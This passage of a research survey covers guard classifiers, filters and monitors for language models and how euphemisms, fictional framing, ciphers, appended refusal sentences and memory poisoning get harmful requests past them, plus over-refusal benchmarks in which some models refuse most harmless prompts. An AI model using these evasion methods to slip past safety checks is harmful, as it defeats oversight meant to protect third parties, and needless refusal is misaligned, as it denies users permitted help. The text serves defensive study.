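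### Defences respond to triggering cues

A rule filter depends by design on triggering cues, which its author lists. Munirathinam ran the regular expressions alone on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. They caught about 92 per cent of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler attacks without such keywords.

Guard classifiers and main models learn cues from examples. Golchin and Wetter audited the wording of the AdvBench and HarmBench collections in *Intent Laundering* (February 2026). Words such as "steal" and phrases such as "without getting caught" were unusually common. They argue that real attackers rarely write so openly. This is plausible, but they compared the collections with a set of maths problems, not with a sample of real harmful requests.

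Their evidence of repetition is stronger. They merged AdvBench requests with a similarity score above 0.9, which reduced the set from 520 to 207. The SRD-GUARD tests described above used 300 AdvBench requests, so by this measure at least 93 were near-copies of others. A defence that recognises one stock phrase can therefore be credited many times for the same ability.

When Golchin and Wetter removed the cues, mean attack success on AdvBench rose from 3.86 to 87.54 per cent across ten models. But they also moved some requests to fictional settings, so the missing cues may not explain the whole rise. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's euphemisms raised weighted success only from about 12 to 22 per cent, though with different requests and scoring. Karne's indirect versions had a larger effect than these euphemisms without relying on fiction, but the model had eight chances to comply with each one.

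Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such features in the training data of WildGuard. They scored the link between each word w and label y with local mutual information,

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) ÷ p(y) ),

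which is high if the word is common and the label is much more frequent when the word is present. The items most strongly linked to the "safe" label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words linked to the "harmful" label included "write", "create" and "generate". Safe examples tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands, so a guard can learn grammar in place of harm. WildGuard also flagged random strings of harm-linked words, which mean nothing, and generally did so more often as the strings got longer.

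The team then tried to reduce this reliance without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the cues, and subtracted part of the guard's score for the shuffled version:

adjusted score = f(x) − α × λ × f(shuffled x),

where α sets the strength of the correction and λ depends on the share of cue words in the prompt. With the full correction for harm-linked words, the share of WildGuard's flags that were correct rose from 69.2 to 75.0 per cent, averaged over six benchmarks. Its detection rate fell from 93.6 to 86.3 per cent. Cue words are therefore useful evidence of harm, and a guard that ignored them would miss more requests like "falsify the accounts".

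To test more directly whether blunt wording affects a guard's verdict, Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's internal activations between indirect and blunt versions of the same requests. Karne then added that difference to the activations while the guard processed other indirect requests. The text of those requests was unchanged, but the share flagged rose from 26 to 100 per cent. A difference computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96 per cent, and a random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that bluntness itself influences the verdict, though it comes from one guard.

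Monitors that use the main model's activations may have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of such monitors, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, from 1.0 to below 0.10. A monitor with no useful information would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so the remaining words must have made harmful prompts usually score lower than harmless ones. The fall therefore probably exaggerates how badly these monitors would do on ordinary mild wording.

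Guards that check replies can learn a different shortcut from their training data, which is to treat any reply containing refusal language as safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (August 2026) examined WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful".

To test this, the team added a standard refusal sentence to harmful replies without changing anything else. The table shows how often at least one of three such sentences, placed at the start of a reply, changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. The controls are three sentences that do not refuse anything.

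| Guard | Refusal sentence | Control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe replies with more varied wording, such as ones that explain a danger or offer other help. The guards differ in other ways too, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. For seven guards, disabling the small set of internal components most involved in the shortcut reduced the average rate from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

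This shortcut matters for the accounts request if the main model apologises but still explains how to backdate invoices. The mild wording has already got the request past the input check, and the apology may then get the reply past the output check.

Training the main model to resist attacks can also teach it cues. In March 2026, Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, studied models trained to resist prompt injection while working as agents. They define trigger bias as a large increase in refusals of texts x that contain a trigger word w:

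P(trained model refuses x | w in x) ≫ P(original model refuses x | w in x).

The test had 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical documents with phrases such as "override timeout settings". StruQ and the two versions of SecAlign are methods for training models to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
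| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta SecAlign | 68.0% | 0.2% |

StruQ and SecAlign made the model worse at both tasks, while Meta SecAlign worsened it much less. The detection figures need caution because Li and Zhao count only refusals, so a model that ignored a hidden instruction and continued its task would count as having missed the attack. The StruQ figure also conflicts with their breakdown by type, in which between 68 and 86 per cent of attacks got through. The last two false refusal rates cannot come from 61 documents, since each document would account for 1.6 per cent.

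The false refusals by the first two methods are more convincing evidence of a learned cue. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a controlled test, where adding one trigger token to harmless text raised false refusals by up to 50 per cent. Neither study measures euphemism, and the attacks in *The Autonomy Tax* use framing, encoding and overrides instead.

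### Safety training covers less wording than the model understands

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises two ways safety training fails, first described by Alexander Wei and colleagues. Competing objectives occur when a request appeals to the model's training to be helpful strongly enough to outweigh its training to be safe, for example by saying that the forged accounts are "for educational purposes". Mismatched generalisation occurs because a model learns language from a vast amount of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand a request whose wording its safety training never covered.

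Euphemism fits mismatched generalisation better, because a phrase like "tidy the books" gives no reason to help. The main model's training data may include accounts of accounting scandals in which people used such phrases, but few examples of refusing requests that contain them. A system prompt does not fill this gap, because it still relies on the model to recognise a harmful request. Guard classifiers built on language models can have the same gap, which may also explain part of the fall that Young measured on new prompts. A rule filter's failures need no such explanation, because it has no wider understanding of language.

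Karne's results partly support this account. Two automated graders both judged the model's answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests that it refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more mildly. A model that had taken the milder wording literally would rarely have given such answers. DogBench's finding that larger models were no safer on coded prompts is also consistent with this account.

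The internal measurements are harder to interpret. Karne measured the model's activations along a direction that normally separates harmful from harmless prompts. For the same 344 requests, the reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower with the milder wording than with the blunt wording. If the model had fully detected the harm and merely failed to refuse, the reading should have stayed high. But the direction may partly measure bluntness instead of harm, as the experiment on Qwen3Guard suggests, so a lower reading does not prove that the model failed to detect the harm.

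A more practical test is to widen the training data and see whether the failures disappear. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, kept the other 197 for testing, and reset the threshold each time to flag 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. The first column of results gives the detection rate for indirect requests that Gemma answers. The next two give false positive rates on harmless requests in indirect wording and on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in "how do I kill a Python process". The last column gives the average detection rate on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

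| Training data | Indirect harmful | Indirect harmless | XSTest harmless | Other harmful sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44.2% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus harmless lookalikes from OR-Bench | 3.5% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33.4% |
| Harmful requests, all three wordings | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64.0% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55.3% |

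Adding the milder wordings to the guard's training data raised detection far more than adding the original requests, which is strong evidence that coverage matters. But because indirect wording appeared only in harmful examples, the guard also began to flag harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of these false alarms but modestly reduced detection.

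The lookalikes had the opposite effect when the harmful examples kept their original wording. OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect and close to a harmful subject, and all of them were labelled "safe". The guard learned to pass anything written in that style and caught almost none of the indirect harmful requests. Adding such prompts to a guard's training data to reduce false alarms could therefore make euphemisms more effective.

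In a final version, Karne used harmless requests with alarming words in all three wordings and penalised the guard for changing its earlier scores on harmless text. This roughly halved the XSTest false alarms, to 4.8 per cent, and the guard still caught 87.6 per cent of the indirect harmful requests. But detection of prompts with persuasive framing fell by 13 percentage points compared with the last row of the table.

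Developers can apply a similar idea to the main model. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes pairing 100 direct requests with jailbroken versions and training the model to refuse both in the same way. This makes sense if the second version has only one plausible purpose. If developers paired "falsify the accounts" with "tidy the books", they would also train the model to refuse honest bookkeepers.

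### The vocabulary keeps changing

Word lists and training sets reflect the language in use when people compiled them, and the euphemism treadmill is one reason that language changes. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023, and trained a jailbreak detector on those from the first month. Its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the following nine months.

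Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts largely solved the problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it cut the miss rate from 4 to 0.3 per cent without any new human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so most new ones were similar enough to older ones for the detector to detect them.

The same method could make euphemisms harder to detect. If the detector labels "tidy the books" harmless the first time, it adds that label to its training data and is then trained on the mistake. Piet and colleagues also assume that the correct label for a text never changes, which is false for terms that acquire a coded meaning, such as "jogger". Their data consists of reusable jailbreak templates, which are long and distinctive, so the miss rates are weak evidence of how fast a detector of euphemisms would become outdated.

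A new term affects rule filters most directly, but the operator can update the list in minutes. A guard classifier may recognise the term from context, but if it does not, correcting it usually requires new labelled examples. The operator can also define the term in the system prompt. Without that definition, the model must rely on context, which was often not enough in the test that replaced opioid slang with Pokémon names.

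Changes in language explain failures on new coded terms better than failures on the accounts request. "Tidy", "books" and "audit" are old words with stable meanings, so even a fully up-to-date defence could let the sentence through.

### When honest and dishonest people send the same text

Suppose 1,000 people send "help me tidy the books before the audit" and 20 of them want forged accounts. The share p who mean harm is 0.02. The most that a defence with only this sentence can do is block each copy with some probability r. Its error rate is then

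E(r) = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r.

The first expression adds the dishonest senders the defence lets through to the honest ones it blocks. Since E(r) is a straight line in r, it is lowest at one end, where r is 0 or 1. So no decision based only on the text can have an error rate below min(p, 1 − p), which statisticians call the Bayes error rate.

| Policy | Dishonest senders helped | Honest senders refused | Error rate |
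|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Block half at random | 10 | 490 | 50% |
| Block everyone | 0 | 980 | 98% |

Answering everyone makes the fewest errors, but the two kinds of error may not be equally bad. If helping a forger costs k times as much as refusing an honest bookkeeper, answering everyone costs 20k and blocking everyone costs 980. Blocking is cheaper when

k > (1 − p) ÷ p = 49.

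An operator who considers one forgery as bad as 10 wrongful refusals should answer, although answering does harm equal to 200 wrongful refusals. If the operator considers a forgery as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, it should block, because answering would do harm equal to 2,000. Blocking still turns away 49 honest people for every forger it stops, and reading the sentence more accurately would not change that ratio.

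The limit applies equally to a word list, a guard classifier and the main model when each has only the sentence. The limit does not depend on an experiment, but applying it requires an estimate of p. Operators rarely have a good estimate because dishonest users seldom reveal themselves.

More information can lower the error rate. Suppose that 12 of the 20 dishonest senders and 5 of the 980 honest ones had mentioned earlier in the conversation that some invoices must not reach the auditor. Only a defence that reads the whole conversation can use those remarks. If it blocks just these 17 senders, it helps 8 dishonest senders and refuses 5 honest ones, making 13 errors instead of 20.

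The same limit affects how researchers score these defences. Karne labelled every indirect request harmful because it came from a harmful original. In real traffic, honest people might send some of the same sentences, and a guard would then sometimes be right to let one through.

### The trade-off with over-refusal

Making a defence stricter about ambiguous wording usually makes it refuse more honest people. Researchers measure this with harmless requests that sound harmful. XSTest has 450 prompts, some unsafe and some that only sound unsafe. AIMS, a group at Stanford University, marks the benchmark as saturated on its *XSTest* page, so it may no longer distinguish the best models well. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts, about 1,000 of them especially hard, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

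Findings differ on whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier finding that safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relationship in 21 open-weight models, with a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench.

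| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that obtained unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata-7B did badly on both. Such differences in quality between models can hide a trade-off within each one. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's terms, a stricter instruction lowers c for one model, while two models can also differ in d′. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the choice of judge greatly changed the unsafe-answer rates but hardly changed the over-refusal rates. Over-refusal results can also depend on the test used. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that two open-weight models, listed as GPT-120B and GPT-20B, scored notably low on OR-Bench but well on other over-refusal tests.

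In a newer benchmark, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 141 prompts about biological research in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group have the same framing but differ in risk. According to the *RefusalBench* results page, nine models refused at least 95 per cent of clearly dangerous prompts, yet their refusals of harmless ones ranged from 3 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 91 per cent for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark ranks models by Youden's J:

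J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

Grok 4.20 therefore has a J of at least 0.92, and Kimi K2.6 has a J of at most 0.09. Someone who looked only at refusals of dangerous prompts would consider them about equally good.

Models also refuse harmless health questions. *Health-ORSC-Bench* has 31,920 harmless prompts that are close to the boundary of what a model should answer and vary in how ambiguous the user's intent is. Among the 30 models tested, those optimised for safety often refused up to 80 per cent of the hard prompts.

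Some deployed models rarely refuse harmless requests themselves, but the safeguards around them are stricter. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 very rarely refuses harmless requests in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests in which the system handed about 8 per cent of tasks in one index, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A second tester reported that the system refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results do not conflict with Anthropic's because they cover different subjects. A developer that considers one harmful answer in biology worse than thousands of refusals is using a very large k.

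The drawbacks also depend on the type of defence. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 defences on six open models with XSTest and a set of ordinary user questions. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering it, reduced the share of unsafe prompts that Gemma-2-9B answered from 11 per cent to zero, but it also made Gemma fully refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts. The self-reminder lowered unsafe answers from 7.5 to 3.0 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B but raised them from 15.0 to 18.5 per cent on Qwen2-7B.

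Perplexity filtering hardly changed the share of unsafe prompts that most of the models answered, yet Zhang and colleagues report that it refused ordinary questions at very high rates. An operator who uses it can therefore block many harmless questions and gain almost no protection against unsafe ones.

Most of these benchmarks measure how often a defence wrongly refuses someone like the trainee auditor, whose honest question contains alarming words. An honest request to "tidy the books" contains none, so a defence could score perfectly on XSTest and still refuse it. Karne's harmless requests in indirect wording come closer to measuring refusals of this second kind. The retrained guard that flagged 16.1 per cent of them flagged only 0.7 per cent of the same kind of harmless prompts in their original wording.

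## Defences that restate the request or judge the answer

Each of the four causes above suggests a repair.

| Cause | Repair | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defences respond to openly harmful words | Restate the request in plain words before scoring it | Several model calls per message |
| Safety training covers too few kinds of wording | Train the model to state the user's intention before it answers | A training run, and a longer reply each time |
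| Honest and dishonest people send the same text | Judge the answer together with the request | A delay, because the model has to write the answer before the check |
| Vocabulary changes | Keep the rules in a memory or a prompt that the operator can edit | One or more model calls per message, and some way of finding mistakes |

### Restating the request before scoring it

Wang and colleagues tested SRD-GUARD against the three prompt-based designs described earlier. It works on the request before it reaches the main model. A rewriting model produces five versions of the request, each stating directly what the user wants. It can leave out a story or a stated purpose, but it is instructed not to add a new aim or weaken a harmful one. Four small open models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and SRD-GUARD averages the four scores for each text.

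If S₀ is the average for the original and S₁ to S₅ are the averages for the rewrites, the risk difference is

Δ = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅) ÷ 5 − S₀.

A positive Δ means that the request looks riskier in plain words. SRD-GUARD then applies these rules:

| Scores | Action |
|---|---|
| Any of the six is 6.0 or higher | Block the request |
| All six are below 3.0 | Send the original to the main model unchanged |
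| Anything else, with Δ above 0 | Send the riskiest rewrite, with a warning |
| Anything else, with Δ at or below 0 | Send the original, with a warning |

Wang and colleagues found that the main model is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request when it receives the riskiest rewrite.

The next table applies the rules to the accounts request, using invented scores.

| Request | S₀ | S₁ to S₅ | Δ | Action |
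|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying accounts, framed as a scene in a novel | 3.5 | 7.0, 7.5, 6.5, 7.0, 7.0 | 3.5 | Block |
| "Tidy the books", with five literal rewrites | 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | −0.2 | Send unchanged |
| "Tidy the books", with one rewrite about hiding problems from the auditor | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 5.0 | 0.7 | Send that rewrite, with a warning |
| "Tidy the books", with one rewrite about falsifying accounts | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 8.0 | 1.3 | Block |

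The method suits the framed request, which explicitly mentions fraud once the rewriter removes the references to the novel. "Tidy the books" doesn't mention fraud, so a rewriter that follows the rule against adding aims will produce five harmless versions, and the forger's request will pass. To catch it, the rewriter would have to guess the forger's aim.

A wrong guess attributes fraud to an honest bookkeeper. In the third row, the main model receives a request to hide problems from the auditor, which the bookkeeper never made, and will probably refuse it. The bookkeeper, who asked for help with ordinary office work, gets a refusal and has no way to correct the misreading.

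Because one suspicious rewrite is enough, occasional guesses add up. Suppose the rewriter reads fraud into the sentence one time in ten. If the five rewrites are independent, the chance that at least one mentions fraud is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

Among the 1,000 senders in the earlier example, SRD-GUARD would then stop about 8 of the 20 forgers and about 400 of the 980 honest people. Rewriting the sentence adds no information about who sent it, so it can't help separate forgers from honest people who send identical text.

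SRD-GUARD stopped most of the attacks it was built for, averaging 91.44 per cent on the uncensored Llama model and 100 per cent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over-refusal was 8 and 12 per cent, about 2 points higher than without a defence and much lower than with intention analysis. The difference in attacks stopped makes sense because SRD-GUARD passes borderline requests to the main model with a warning and relies on that model to refuse them.

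Wang and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The table averages the three attacks.

| Version | Attacks stopped, Llama | Over-refusal, Llama | Attacks stopped, DeepSeek | Over-refusal, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.4% | 8.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| No rewriting | 50.7% | 8.5% | 64.5% | 16.5% |
| One scorer instead of four | 90.3% | 37.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| No decision rules | 79.3% | 24.5% | 79.5% | 32.5% |

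Rewriting accounts for much of the protection, while the extra scorers mainly prevent false refusals. However, in the cipher test on Llama, adding a fifth scorer lowered the share of attacks stopped from 85 to 66 per cent and raised over-refusal from 8 to 32 per cent. The thresholds of 3.0 and 6.0 therefore seem to suit these four scorers in particular, and an operator who changed a scorer would have to set the thresholds again.

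The system must compute 24 risk scores for each message as well as rewrite it, so it needs much more hardware than a single classifier. The tests cover framing and encoding but not euphemism, and the attackers did not adapt their prompts to the rewriting step.

SRD-GUARD looks for a restatement that seems riskier than the original. A milder restatement can also be a warning sign, and *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. One model call breaks the request into labelled parts, another rebuilds the request from those parts alone, and a third compares the rebuilt version with the original. DoubtProbe blocks the request if the rebuilt version is weaker, more generic or missing important content. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original, and either check can block the request.

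If a user wrote "falsify the accounts" and the rebuilt request said "prepare the accounts", comparing the two would reveal the softening. But if the user wrote "tidy the books", which is already soft, a faithful reconstruction would match it and raise no suspicion.

The reconstruction check was similarly weak against fluent text. Without a defence, 42.8 per cent of a set of role-play prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5-72B. The reconstruction check alone reduced this to 42.3 per cent, and both checks together reduced it to 24.9 per cent. On requests hidden in code and ciphers, the reconstruction check alone reduced success from 15.2 to 0.4 per cent.

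DoubtProbe refused about 2 per cent of harmless requests. Half of these requests looked suspicious, but the undefended model refused none of them, so they were probably easy. The checks run while the main model writes its answer, which kept the added delay to about 5 per cent in a small timing test. Yin and colleagues didn't test euphemism, but they ran three automated attackers that revised their prompts against the defended system. The attackers succeeded on 4, 10 and 22 per cent of harmful goals.

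### Training the model to state the intention first

Intention analysis relies on a prompt, so the result depends on how well the model can already infer the user's intent. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) instead train the model to infer intent, using a method they call INTENT-FT.

The small training set included 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with a plain version. A larger "teacher" model, DeepSeek-V3, received both versions, explained how the disguised one leads to the plain one, and then wrote a safe reply. The model in training received only the disguised request and learned to produce the explanation and the reply. Another 500 examples paired harmless requests with harmless intentions, so that the model would learn to state an intention every time without assuming it is harmful.

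The table compares attack success rates against INTENT-FT and prompt-only intention analysis. PAIR and the adaptive attack both search for wording that works.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention analysis | INTENT-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepInception | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive attack | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | DeepInception | 63% | 0% | 6% |
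| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive attack | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | DeepInception | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive attack | 63% | 48% | 0% |

The prompt alone was enough against DeepInception's fixed fictional framing. Training made a clear difference when the attacker could keep searching, especially on Qwen, where the prompt barely helped.

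These rates count only replies that a judge scored 10 out of 10 for harm, so they exclude partly harmful ones. Qwen's replies to the adaptive attack still averaged 7.5 with INTENT-FT, which suggests that many of the attacks counted as failures produced harmful content.

The team also copied the trained models' stated intentions into the context of untrained models. This prevented most of the jailbreaks on Llama and GPT-4.1-mini but had a limited effect on Qwen, which the team attributes to Qwen's weaker safety training. Decoding a request therefore isn't enough if the model tends not to refuse the decoded version.

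INTENT-FT had mixed effects on ordinary ability. It lowered Llama's score on a set of school maths problems by 2.2 points, compared with 6.0 for intention analysis, but it lowered the model's score on a science test by 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.1 for intention analysis. On 250 harmless XSTest prompts, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often with INTENT-FT than with no defence. In one example, where a user asks how to "smash" an exam, the trained model took this to mean doing well, while other defences led the model to refuse or to suspect cheating. The figurative meaning here is the harmless one, which is nearly the reverse of "tidy the books".

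An operator needs to be able to train the model, which not every provider allows. For GPT-4.1-mini, the team had to double the proportion of harmless examples to reduce the risk that OpenAI's automatic moderation would flag the training data.

Yeo and colleagues tested framing and automated search that adapts attacks to the model's replies, but they did not test euphemism. Extending the method to euphemism would be difficult because the teacher needs the right answer. If developers supplied "falsify the accounts" as the meaning of "tidy the books", the trained model would learn to treat ordinary bookkeeping requests as suspicious. The training set would need conversations in which earlier remarks reveal an intent to falsify the accounts, along with similar ones in which the user only wants the receipts sorted.

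### Judging the answer as well as the request

An answer that helps a forger usually has to be more explicit than the request. The user can write "tidy the books" and expect the model to infer the rest, but advice on forgery has to mention which invoices to backdate or which entries to change. A guard that checks the reply can detect these details even if the request looked harmless.

Reading the reply also helps when a bookkeeper and a forger send the same request. If the model takes "tidy" literally and explains how to match receipts to bank statements, the operator can send that answer to both, because it helps the bookkeeper and gives the forger nothing useful. The operator doesn't have to guess who is asking, as long as the harmful answer looks different from the harmless one.

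A harmful answer may not look harmful on its own. The model may continue the euphemism and advise moving "awkward" invoices into the next quarter, or the user may ask for a reply in agreed code words. A phishing email is meant to look like an ordinary message from a bank, and a speech built around a dogwhistle may contain no hostile word. An explicit answer can also be legitimate, as when an auditor asks how people falsify accounts. In such cases the guard needs the request as well as the reply.

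In *Verifying Intent and Harm*, Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that runs after the main model has drafted a reply. One language model assesses the intent of the request and another assesses the harm in the reply. Each then reads the other's assessment and can revise its own. A third model, the judge, resolves any disagreement and decides whether the user receives the reply.

The researchers ran the same verifier on the request alone, the reply alone, and both together to measure how much using both helps. The table gives the F1 scores.

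| Type of harm | Both | Request only | Reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.889 |
| Other harmful content | 0.958 | 0.901 | 0.926 |
| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.956 | 0.944 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.961 | 0.912 | 0.887 |
| Prompt injection | 0.934 | 0.846 | 0.811 |

For malicious code, which a user can request under an innocent description, the reply was more informative than the request. The request was slightly more informative for phishing. Using both was best in every category. The tests had no category for advice on forging accounts, but it would probably resemble malicious code because its harm also lies in specific instructions.

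Without the judge, a verifier that blocked an exchange when either of the first two models objected caught 94.1 per cent of unsafe exchanges, but it also blocked 22.1 per cent of harmless ones on sensitive subjects. When both models had to object, it blocked 4.2 per cent of the harmless exchanges but caught only 70.4 per cent of the unsafe ones. With the judge and two rounds of discussion, it caught 91.8 per cent of the unsafe exchanges and blocked 6.2 per cent of the harmless ones.

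Verification took 2.81 seconds and 1,740 tokens per exchange to reach this accuracy, compared with 1.12 seconds and 690 tokens for a single model making one decision. Thota and colleagues recommend the verifier only for uncertain or high-risk exchanges.

They also tested attackers who know the verifier's structure but not its instructions. Another language model rewrote 8,413 harmful requests to look educational or defensive, for example by presenting a phishing email as staff training. Attack success rose from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent, and to 8.9 per cent when the prompts also included arguments meant to sway the judge. For a single model that reasoned step by step, the corresponding rates were 12.8, 21.9 and 24.1 per cent.

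The 4.1 per cent figure looks too favourable. The paper defines attack success as the share of unsafe examples that get past the defence, so a verifier that catches 91.8 per cent of unsafe exchanges should have a rate of 8.2 per cent. The adaptive attack was also fairly weak, because the attacking model did not learn from failures as a persistent person would. The rewrites used framing, so there is again no result for euphemism.

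Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use the same principle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the newer version, which includes exchange classifiers that evaluate the request and the reply together. An exchange classifier can therefore take account of a request for code words when it evaluates a reply that uses them. To save computation, a lightweight classifier screens exchanges first, and a stronger one then examines the doubtful ones.

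The researchers compared these separate classifiers with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations. Their probe read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They trained it on probabilities from a classifier built from the same model, and needed about a quarter of the available examples. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The best probe resisted attacks nearly as well as the separate classifiers, and combining a probe with a separate classifier gave better protection with less computation.

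This result is more encouraging than Latent Guard's on persuasive framing, possibly because the probe was trained on complete exchanges and not on requests alone. But the 0.1 per cent refusal rate was measured in general conversations, and the rate could be much higher at a firm whose staff ask about fraud every day.

The classifiers are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful questions and may take determined attackers a long time to develop. A euphemism for one kind of fraud is a different problem, and the comparison of probes and classifiers includes no separate figure for it.

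### Rules that the operator can update without retraining

Defences need to change quickly to handle new coded terms. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety knowledge in a memory outside the guard model. Each entry describes one attack strategy and gives the conditions for blocking a request and those for permitting a similar harmless one.

For the accounts request, an entry's blocking conditions might cover changing, removing or backdating records so that auditors miss something, and its permitting conditions might cover sorting, matching and completing records. Such an entry would help with a request that mentions hiding invoices, but "Help me tidy the books before the audit" doesn't clearly meet either set of conditions. When a request arrives, the system retrieves the entries closest to it in meaning, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses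 the rest to make its decision. If the guard makes a mistake, another model can add, revise or delete an entry.

When the researchers stopped pairing harmful requests with harmless ones during updates, refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.5 to 15.3 per cent in tests of ordinary requests and from 6.3 to 26.2 per cent in tests of agent tasks. Karne found a similar effect when retraining Qwen3Guard without indirectly worded harmless requests.

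To simulate a new kind of attack, the team left one attack method out of the guard's initial memory, then let the guard learn from a stream of requests that used it. The table shows the results before and after these updates for two such methods, one that adds persuasive arguments and one that scrambles characters.

| Attack | Test | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
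| Persuasion | Ordinary requests | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| Persuasion | Agent tasks | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
| Scrambled characters | Ordinary requests | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% |
| Scrambled characters | Agent tasks | 33.0% → 6.5% | 8.0% → 17.6% |

Learning helped in every case, but persuasion remained much harder to block than altered text. Although the initial memory in the main tests contained examples of persuasion, the guard still let through 53.2 per cent of the persuasive agent tasks.

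The updates depend on detecting the guard's mistakes. In this experiment, a reviewing model judged each exchange, and the benchmark included a harmless counterpart for every harmful request. An operator would have to find or write those counterparts. If the reviewing model took "tidy the books" literally, it would leave the memory unchanged, and the guard would keep missing the euphemism.

Attackers can poison a memory that learns from users. When 20 per cent of the memory's entries were poisoned and the attacker fully knew its format, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8 to 32.1 per cent, while the share of harmful requests that got through stayed at or below 2.5 per cent. Giving unvetted entries less weight removed the effect. Choi and colleagues did not test attackers who also knew the guard's instructions, and none of their attacks used plain euphemism.

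In *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the system adds a harmful request to its collection of known attacks if the request passes the input check but the output check catches the answer. The collection started empty, and the system's average detection rate rose from 3.3 to 80.0 per cent after about 90 attack prompts.

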